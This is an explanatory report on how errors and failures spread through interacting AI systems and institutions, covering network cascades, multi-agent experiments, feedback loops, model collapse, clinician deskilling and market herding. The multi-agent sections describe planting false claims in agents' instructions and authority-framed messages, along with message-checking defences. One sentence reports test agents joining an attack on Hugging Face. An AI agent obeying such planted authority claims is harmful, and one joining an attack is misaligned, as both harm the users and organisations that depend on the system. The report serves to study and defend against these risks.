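In Motter and Lai's model, the load on each node is the number of shortest routes through the network that pass through it, so some nodes carry more than others. In networks where a few nodes carried much of the traffic, losing one of them could set off a large cascade, while losing a random node rarely did. For AI, the equivalent of a busy node could be a large model provider whose customers all turn to its rivals when it stops working. Software that automatically repeats failed requests can add to the load.

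More spare capacity would help, but it is expensive to keep. In a later paper, *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter showed that shutting down some lightly loaded nodes just after the first failure can make the cascade smaller, because those nodes create more traffic than they handle. Hospitals do something similar when they postpone routine operations in an emergency. An overloaded hospital can also stay open with longer waits, whereas an overloaded node in the model stops completely, so the model probably exaggerates how suddenly hospitals would fail.

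### Two networks that need each other

In September 2003, a power cut spread across almost all of Italy. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues used it as their main example in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). When power stations shut down, parts of the communication network that controlled the grid lost electricity, which caused more stations to fail.

AI could create a similar dependence. Suppose regional grid operators use AI to balance supply and demand, and the data centres that run the AI need electricity from those operators. The operators form one network and the data centres another, with links inside each that carry power or data. Each operator is also paired with one data centre, and the two depend on each other. An operator or data centre fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network.

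When a storm disables some of the operators, their data centres stop. This cuts off other data centres from the main part of their network, so they stop too, and the operators that depend on them fail. The process repeats until no more nodes fail. If both networks have random links, with k links per node on average, and a share p of the operators survives the storm, the share P of each network that still works at the end satisfies

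P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the working part of its own network. It is squared because a node and its partner must both be connected.

With four links per node, an initial loss of 38 per cent of the operators leaves about 37 per cent of each network working, but a loss of 39 per cent leaves almost nothing. A single network with the same number of links shrinks gradually, and part of it stays connected until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. An official who saw more than a third of the system still working could not tell from that how close it was to collapse.

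This abrupt collapse depends on the assumption that no node can work without its partner. In another 2010 paper on interdependent networks, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without the other network. Backup generators at data centres have this effect, as do grid staff who can balance supply without AI. The danger grows if operators give up such backups because the AI has been reliable.

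### Planted errors in groups of AI agents

These models show what would happen at a given rate of spread, but they do not establish the rate. Researchers have begun to measure it in groups of AI agents that work on a task by reading one another's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, described the spread of one false claim with this equation:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

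Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. The number aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one message that contains it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round.

The first part of the equation covers agents that keep the claim, and the rest covers agents that newly adopt it. If β is 0.4 and an agent reads two others that rely on the claim, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. With three such sources, the chance is 78 per cent.

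While few agents have the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. It measures how strongly the network multiplies a small signal over many rounds. It is 3 for four agents that all read one another and about 1.7 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with three workers. The ratio βρ(A)/δ serves as R. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 in the first group, where the claim spreads, and 0.87 in the second, where it dies out.

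Xie and colleagues tested how far an error would spread in six frameworks, which are software packages for building groups of agents. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and, on average, 89 per cent of agents in the sixth, LangChain. The groups included agents that reviewed the work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

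However, the groups had only three or four agents. Agents are also designed to follow their standing instructions, so the experiment resembles a company configuring an agent wrongly more than an agent making a chance mistake. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. The claim rarely reached the final output, except in one setting, where it did so in 47 per cent of runs. It spread much more often when it appeared to carry authority. When the message presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it reached the final output in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks.

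How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 10 per cent of the agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. Among institutions, the coordinator's nearest counterpart is a registry or data service that many of them consult, so checks are likely to be most effective there.

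The shape of a network only partly explains how errors spread. LangGraph and CrewAI both use a coordinator, but messages that claimed authority succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of runs in LangGraph and only 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. The spread condition also fails for chains in which each agent reads only earlier ones. These chains have a spectral radius of 0, so the condition predicts no lasting growth, yet the error reached 89 per cent of agents in one chain and all of them in another. The condition describes growth over many rounds, while an error needs to pass only three times to reach the end of a chain of four. At the transmission rate of 0.92 that Xie and colleagues estimated for chains, it would do so 78 per cent of the time. They present their ratio as a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

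Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the error had affected an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work. This measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked just as well as early ones. The result supports checking early, when there is less to repair, but it does not show that agents resist late correction.

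### Where errors shrink

Other experiments found that errors often fade. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that language models made on their own, rather than planted ones. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more poorly supported claims.

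In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. From each answer to the next, agents corrected 35 per cent of the tracked claims, made 7 per cent worse and deleted 11 per cent. Deleting a claim lowers the score without correcting anything. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. If a hospital used such agents to summarise a patient's history, they might delete an allergy along with an unsupported guess.

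The choice of models also accounts for part of the fall in the score. The published averages imply that in these runs GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3, which had the best (lowest) score, third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338 going last, compared with about 0.418 going first. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to reduce errors, but by roughly half as much as the main result suggests.

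Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a simple linear model. If each agent passes on a fraction α of the previous error score and adds a fixed amount c of its own, the score in a long chain settles at

c/(1 − α)

provided that α is between −1 and 1. With c at 0.1, the score settles at 0.2 if α is 0.5 and at 0.5 if α is 0.8. This is the same sum as for the expected size of a cascade, and it shows that errors can persist in a long chain even when every agent removes some of them. The researchers left the estimation of α to later work. They also planned chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but they report no results for either.

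In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in groups of AI agents. They tested three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents, including voting, debate and a simple sequence. When one agent received the error, the accuracy of the final answers fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In the second case the error was a common cause of failure, and it did more harm because no agent had a correct version to compare it with.

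Differences in the experiments' conditions help to explain why their results disagree. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the error spread when it was presented with the authority of an instruction or a policy, but usually did not when it was presented as a plain claim. In the other two studies, agents could compare an error with the original question or with messages that did not contain it. An error seems more likely to grow when later agents have no independent source to check it against and have a reason to defer to the earlier agent. No experiment has yet varied both conditions in the same groups of agents.

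Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how much an error would change the final answer. Their method, REPA, runs the same task with and without a planted error, then measures how much each agent's input changes and how much its output changes in response. To predict the overall effect, it multiplies these responses along each route from the error to the final answer and adds the results. If one agent passes on 50 per cent of a change and the next passes on 40 per cent of what it receives, 20 per cent of the original change reaches the final answer by that route.

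The researchers compared the predicted and actual effects on questions they had not used to build the model. REPA's rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts all the cases in the right order, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly from the original error without measuring the agents in between. REPA's numerical predictions were only slightly better, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can therefore help a developer decide which arrangement of agents to worry about most, but not how much damage to expect. The AI model that scored the changes was told about the planted error and instructed to ignore it, so the scoring was not fully blind.

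### Checks placed between agents

A developer can slow the spread by lowering β or raising δ. Xie and colleagues tried to do both with software that checks messages between agents. The software splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence.

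When a claim neither follows from the record nor contradicts it, the fastest setting passes it on with a warning. The strictest setting uses a language model to check every such claim against a knowledge base, and an intermediate setting does this only for agents in central positions. The researchers compared these settings with asking each agent to review its own work. The table shows averages across three frameworks and three kinds of inserted message. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.

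| Method | Final output free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fastest checks | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Intermediate checks | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strictest checks | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fastest setting produced most of the gain. The strictest one used almost three times as many tokens and kept only another 5 per cent of runs free of the error. When the researchers kept detection on but turned blocking off, 3 per cent of runs stayed free of the error, about the same as with no checks. An institution that only logs suspicious messages should therefore expect little protection.

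The effect of a check also depends on what it does with the rest of the message. Another safety filter replaced the whole of any message it flagged as unsafe. This kept 79 per cent of final outputs free of the error, but only 11 per cent of runs gave a usable result, which is too few for a hospital to use the filter.

The checks slowed the spread but may not prevent it over a longer period. In LangGraph, the fastest setting cut the estimated transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents with the error fell from 80 to 18 per cent. But the estimate of δ was 0, so the condition for spread still held, and the equation predicts that the error would eventually reach more agents. The inserted messages also did not adapt to the checks, whereas a determined attacker's messages might.

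The method needs a reliable record. The researchers could build one because their tasks had known answers, but a bank that receives a report about an unfamiliar company may have nothing to compare it with. A checking model that tends to make the same mistakes as the agents may also approve their errors.

Checks take time and money, so developers have to decide where to put them. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent and gave it relevant documents, while the other agents worked as before. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and the group used 16 per cent more tokens than it did without documents. Giving the documents to every agent used considerably more tokens. It worked much better than giving them to one agent with one of the three models, about as well with another and slightly worse with the third. Giving documents to one well-chosen agent can therefore achieve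 much of the benefit, but a developer would have to test this for each model.

### From groups of agents to institutions

No comparable experiment has measured how errors spread among real institutions. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe research on these risks as only beginning. They explored the risks through scenarios about an electricity grid and a social welfare system. They also argue that the risks depend on the field, because the pattern of connections behind a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else. If so, the transmission rate measured among four software agents is a poor guide to the rate among banks, which may itself be a poor guide to the rate among hospitals.

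Large groups of AI agents can cause harm outside a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. But those agents all belonged to one company, and an error spreading between institutions usually has to get past delays, staff and contracts.

Delays help if people use the time to find errors. Suppose each institution exchanges records with ten partners every night, and each partner has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a particular false record in each exchange. Staff find and remove a quarter of the remaining false records each day. By the formula of Xie and colleagues, R is roughly 10 × 0.02/0.25 = 0.8, and the expected cascade is five institutions. If AI agents exchange the records twice a day, with the same chance of accepting the false record each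 time, and staff work no faster, R rises to about 1.6 and the error tends to keep spreading.

In most of the groups that Xie and colleagues studied, the estimated δ was close to zero, so agents that had adopted an error almost never dropped it. Staff who can telephone a customer or look at a patient have sources that those agents lacked. This is the best reason to expect errors to spread less easily between institutions than in the laboratory, but it applies only where staff check. A clerk who finds the same fraud warning in three databases may count it as three confirmations, even if two of the databases copied it from the third.

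Contracts can limit what an AI agent may do without approval. They can also require an institution to tell its partners when it corrects a record, since the partners would otherwise keep using their false copies. A partner may later send the false record back, and an AI agent with no note of the correction could accept it again.

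## Feedback loops between AI systems and the institutions that use them

A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a system's output comes back as its input, as when a false record returns to the bank that first sent it. Some loops weaken the initial change. For example, when ambulances avoid a full hospital, it empties and can take patients again. Other loops strengthen the change, so a small error can grow without any further fault. AI can create such loops through the decisions institutions base on its predictions, the data developers use to train later models, and the skills of the staff who use it.

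### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a bank's model predicts that a group of borrowers is likely to default, so the bank charges them more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default. The bank then retrains the model on records that include these extra defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

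Suppose 1 per cent of the group would default if the bank added nothing to the interest rate for risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to charge more, which adds e percentage points to the real default rate. If the model learns the latest rate every time the bank retrains it, then

next estimate = 1 + e × last estimate

With e at 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, the estimates go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the bank's prediction matches the share of borrowers who default, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, and here it equals 1/(1 − e). With e at 1.2, the estimates go 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing. They would pass 100 per cent at the seventeenth retraining, although a real bank would have stopped lending to the group long before then.

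Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change. In the bank example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

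Without the condition, retraining is not guaranteed to settle, a point the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. Suppose an app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge. Drivers avoid the bridge, so no jam forms, and the next version predicts a clear road. The drivers return and the bridge jams. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which the model alternates between two wrong answers however often its owner retrains it.

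A stable point can also be a bad outcome. In the bank example, the bank's own predictions cause half the defaults at the stable point, yet the model looks perfectly accurate in the bank's records. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the error at a stable point can be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable error.

Even minimising error may be a poor goal when a model's predictions affect outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that becomes more likely as a model's prediction of it rises. Suppose the outcome has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the model predicts 50 per cent, and every 10 points added to the prediction add 2.5 points to the real chance. The stable prediction, which matches the real chance it produces, is about 77 per cent. But the average squared error is lowest when the model predicts 90 per cent and the real chance is 80 per cent, because a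 more certain outcome is easier to predict. A developer who aims only for accuracy could therefore produce a model that makes people more predictable.

These results are mathematical proofs, and they don't show how large e is at any real bank. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they assumed how applicants would react to the model. Kolt and colleagues mention a similar loop in house prices but don't measure it either.

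Loans take months or years to fail, so this loop runs slowly. The bank is best placed to observe it, but ordinary accuracy checks will not reveal it. The bank could randomly assign different interest rates to borrowers with the same predicted risk and compare how many default. If the rate makes a large difference, the bank could weaken the loop by limiting how much a prediction can raise the interest rate.

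### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

The bank at least learns what happened to everyone who borrowed from it. A police force that uses AI to direct patrols learns less, because officers discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B.

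1. Each day, the force draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was. The area without an officer never adds a ball.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Each area's long-run share of patrols is then random, with every share equally likely. There is a 20 per cent chance that one area will end up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. This split would seem justified by the force's records, since most of its recorded crimes would come from that area.

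Suppose officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. A force that divided its patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 per cent of them to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that the model eventually sends every patrol to B.

Because the rates are so close, B would reach 90 per cent of patrols only after more than 30 billion recorded crimes, assuming the urn starts with one ball of each colour and both counts grow at their average rates. Over any realistic period, chance discoveries in the first weeks would affect the split of patrols more than the difference in crime would.

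The loop ran much faster in a simulation based on two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, where the estimated rates of drug crime were further apart, at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The simulation also removed 1 per cent of the urn's balls each day to imitate software that uses only recent records. The neighbourhood with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, in proportion to its crime, but its share of patrols approached 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

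Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. If people in one area report less because they distrust the police, this underreporting would also distort the records.

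Ensign and colleagues propose that police keep all crimes reported by residents but discard crimes discovered by officers in proportion to how often officers visit the area. If 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and 10 per cent to area B, the force ignores 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. New records of discovered crimes then accumulate at 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in B. Both factors equal 0.09, so the two areas' records grow at different rates only if their crime rates differ.

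The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could apply it without the vendor's help. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, predictions varied widely from run to run without the correction. With it, they stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy. The force would also have to discard many of the crimes it discovers from the data, as many as 82 per cent if two areas had equal crime rates and one received 90 per cent of patrols. Ensign and colleagues warn that the method may fail if officers find a larger share of the crime in some places than in others.

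This evidence comes from simulations with realistic starting data, not from measurements of a real police force's patrols over time. A force or an outside auditor could look for the loop by comparing police records with surveys that ask residents about crime. Banks and employers have a similar problem because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. To find out, they could accept a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject.

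### Models that learn from earlier models

Developers train new models on text and images from the web, some of which earlier models produced. To see what can go wrong, suppose a laboratory fits a bell curve to the blood pressure of 100 patients. It draws 100 artificial readings from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The standard formula measures the spread of each sample around the sample's own average, which makes the spread look slightly too small. The expected variance therefore falls to 99/100 of its previous value at each step, and after 100 generations it is

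0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in the formula keeps the expected variance constant. But in a typical run it still falls to a similar level, because a few runs with very large variances hold up the average.

Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the average stays the same, extreme readings found in one in 22 patients will appear in only about one in 1,000 artificial patients.

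Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this process, called model collapse, widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The most pessimistic results assume that developers replace all their old data with the latest model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that if developers instead keep the old data and add the new, the error in linear models stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

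The bell curve shows why. If each generation adds an equal batch to the pool, the batch from generation t makes up only 1/t of the total. Its sampling error adds to the expected squared error in the average by at most 1/t² of the first generation's amount. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, the total expected squared error is always less than 1.65 times the first generation's.

Developers also collect new human data, usually without being able to separate it from generated data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that a fitted bell curve then approaches the true one exactly when

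Σ (1 − αₜ) × nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

αₜ is the generated share of batch t, nₜ is the size of the batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after the developer adds it. With equal batches, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, is therefore enough for the error to shrink towards zero. If the real share shrank as 1/t, the sum would be finite and some error would always remain.

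However, a small share of real data reduces the error very slowly. In this model, halving the expected squared error in the average requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about two when most of the new data are real, and by about 32 when nine tenths are generated.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier studies implied. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators can drift away from the real data because of one approximation in how they produce images, even without sampling error. The bell-curve results leave out errors of this kind because they assume that the real data also follow a bell curve. Those results suggest that collapse is avoidable in principle, but they don't establish a safe minimum of real data for a large model.

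Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model whose error levels off can still have collapsed. Researchers agree more about the effect of training only on generated data, which makes collapse inevitable according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

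Laboratory experiments have produced the loop, but the models that institutions use have not visibly collapsed. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models are still improving dramatically, and Kolt and colleagues add that developers of reasoning models have relied heavily on synthetic data. A narrower version of the loop seems more plausible for institutions. For example, doctors might write patient notes with an AI that tends to leave out unusual symptoms. If a developer trained the next model on those notes, its training data would include fewer unusual symptoms than the patients had.

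Each round of this loop takes as long as the developer needs to release a new model. The loop would be hard to observe because the hospital does not see the training data and the developer may not know which notes a model wrote. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), many proposed remedies assume that the person applying them controls the training, knows which model produced the data or has labels for it. A hospital can supply the labels by marking AI-written notes when staff save them. The developer can then keep older human-written notes in the training data and give the marked AI-written notes less weight.

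### Skills that staff stop practising

Staff who rely on AI may get less practice doing the work themselves and so become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI tool misses 10 of every 100 growths in patients' bowels, and the doctor spots 6 of those 10, so together they miss 4. If the doctor later spots a fifth fewer, together they miss about 5. A hospital that tested only the tool would not detect this decline, because the tool works exactly as before.

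The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed a study of four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced the tool and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

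A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used a detection tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means that doctors were as likely to find such a polyp after the tool was removed as before they used it.

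| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With the tool | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without the tool | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. For experienced doctors, an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fall within both studies' intervals. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly small growths, many of which the Norwegian study would not have counted.

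The Polish study has other weaknesses. Patients before and after the change differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured, but there may be others. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

The effect may also come from habit rather than lack of practice. The Polish doctors used the tool for some examinations and worked without it for others, so they never stopped practising, but they may have become used to waiting for the software's marker. Zhou cites research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection tool was on. If habit is the cause, the effect might fade once a hospital removes the tool, and the hospital in Norway did remove it before measuring its doctors again.

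Some evidence also suggests that doctors follow AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes experiments in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced doctors' accuracy, and a trial in which they misled even physicians trained in how AI works. These experiments measured misplaced trust at one moment and did not test whether months of using AI make doctors worse at catching its errors.

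If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, that loss can appear within three months. Hospitals can look for it by tracking each doctor's results with and without AI, as Sánchez recommends. Doctors could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Regular work without the tool may help, but the Polish result suggests that alternating between working with and without it might not be enough.

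### Loops that exist only in diagrams

Researchers have proposed longer feedback loops than anyone has measured. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes one in which organisations ask AI for help with problems so complex that they cannot easily check the answers. Hidden errors lead them to trust the AI more than they should, so they oversee it less and use it more. Their staff lose the ability to reason about such problems themselves, and other organisations copy what appears to be a success. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) connects misplaced trust, overload, lost skills and unclear accountability in a similar model, intended as a basis for future testing.

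Each arrow in these diagrams is plausible, and some are supported by evidence, but a closed circle of arrows does not show that a problem will grow without limit. Suppose a hospital's reliance on AI rises by 10 points on some scale, this lowers staff skill by 4 points, and the lower skill raises reliance by another 2 points. Each round then adds a fifth of the previous rise, so reliance rises by 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5 points in total, of which the loop contributes only 2.5. As with a cascade, reliance would grow without limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before. The same arithmetic applies when falling prices trigger more selling, or when hurried software repairs cause outages that need further repairs.

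Engineers can explore such diagrams with system-dynamics models, which give every arrow a size and a delay, but someone still has to measure those sizes. For the loop through staff, a hospital would have to follow the same doctors over several rounds and record how much they rely on AI, how well they work without it and how many of its errors they catch. The Polish study measured only how well doctors worked without the tool. The Norwegian trial also measured how well doctors worked with it, but it covered only one introduction and removal of the tool, and its results do not show how many of the tool's errors the doctors caught.

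## Financial markets in which many firms' AI reacts to the same signal

A feedback loop can run in minutes in a financial market, where one fund's sale lowers the price that every other fund sees. Loops that run through loans or medical skills take months. Investors herd when many buy or sell the same thing at the same time. Similar AI models could make herding more common because they may interpret the same news in the same way. Their joint reaction has a common cause, but the resulting sales can start a cascade.

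### How selling leads to more selling

The process has five steps:

1. Bad news lowers the price of a share.
2. Several funds use similar models, which treat the fall as a reason to sell, so their orders arrive almost together.
3. Few investors want to buy at that moment, and the price falls further.
4. Funds that borrowed to buy the share reach their limits on debt or losses and have to sell, whatever their models predict.
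5. These sales lower the price again, which brings more funds to their limits.

Suppose a group of funds owns shares worth £10 billion, of which it borrowed £8 billion. Its lenders let it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the price falls by 1 per cent, the funds lose £100 million. Their own money shrinks from £2 billion to £1.9 billion, so they may hold only £9.5 billion of shares. They have £9.9 billion, so they must sell £400 million. If every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1.25 per cent, the rounds go as follows:

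| Round | Fall in price | Funds' loss | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | £100 million | £400 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | £48 million | £190 million |
| 3 | 0.24% | £22 million | £88 million |
| 4 | 0.11% | £10 million | £40 million |

The price ends up about 1.9 per cent lower, nearly twice the original fall. At the start, each fall is larger or smaller than the one before by a factor of

(L − 1) × A × k

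Here L is the most the funds may hold in shares, as a multiple of their own money, A is the value of their shares in billions of pounds, and k is the fall in price for each £1 billion sold. In the example, the factor is 4 × 10 × 0.0125 = 0.5. If buyers were so scarce that £1 billion of sales lowered the price by 3 per cent, the factor would be 1.2, and each fall would at first be larger than the last.

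Similar models make this worse in two ways. They prompt sales before any lender demands them, so the first round is larger. They also remove buyers, because some rivals with different models might see the lower price as a bargain and buy, which would keep k low, but if the rivals' models also recommend selling, k rises just when the funds have to sell.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known rapid crash involved much simpler software than today's AI. US share prices had already fallen on 6 May 2010 when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

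The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them. They then traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

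The price of E-Minis fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

A second crisis occurred in individual shares, which had few buyers because many firms' systems had stopped trading in response to the unusual price movements. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. By about 3 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

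Many readers took the official report to blame the mutual fund's order. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in the contract. It added that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. This fits the regulators' figures, which show that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But an order that is a small part of a day's trading can still matter when buyers are scarce.

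In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. They said he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash. They pointed to the state of the market and the way a mutual fund's automated program sold. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders had not changed their usual pattern of trading as prices fell, which suggests that software can make a crash worse while operating as usual.

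The Flash Crash shows how automated systems can drive one another, but it is a weaker example of herding because one seller's program played such a large part. A better example is August 2007, when many funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within days while the overall market moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large fund had sold quickly, which caused losses at others holding similar shares and led them to sell too. They inferred this from simulated returns because the funds kept their trades secret.

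### Two kinds of AI in a simulated run on a fund

Whether AI investors herd may depend on how they reach decisions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, tested this with a simulated mutual fund. Fifty investors own one share each, and 30 of them can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay this, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it gets a poor price in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

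2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the fund's investments are doing. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 investors do, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. An investor should therefore stay only if it expects fewer than 20 others to leave. Below 0.5, withdrawing is always better, and above 0.77, staying is always better. In between, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes.

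The researchers first used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Each agent keeps a score for staying and another for withdrawing. After each round, it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff

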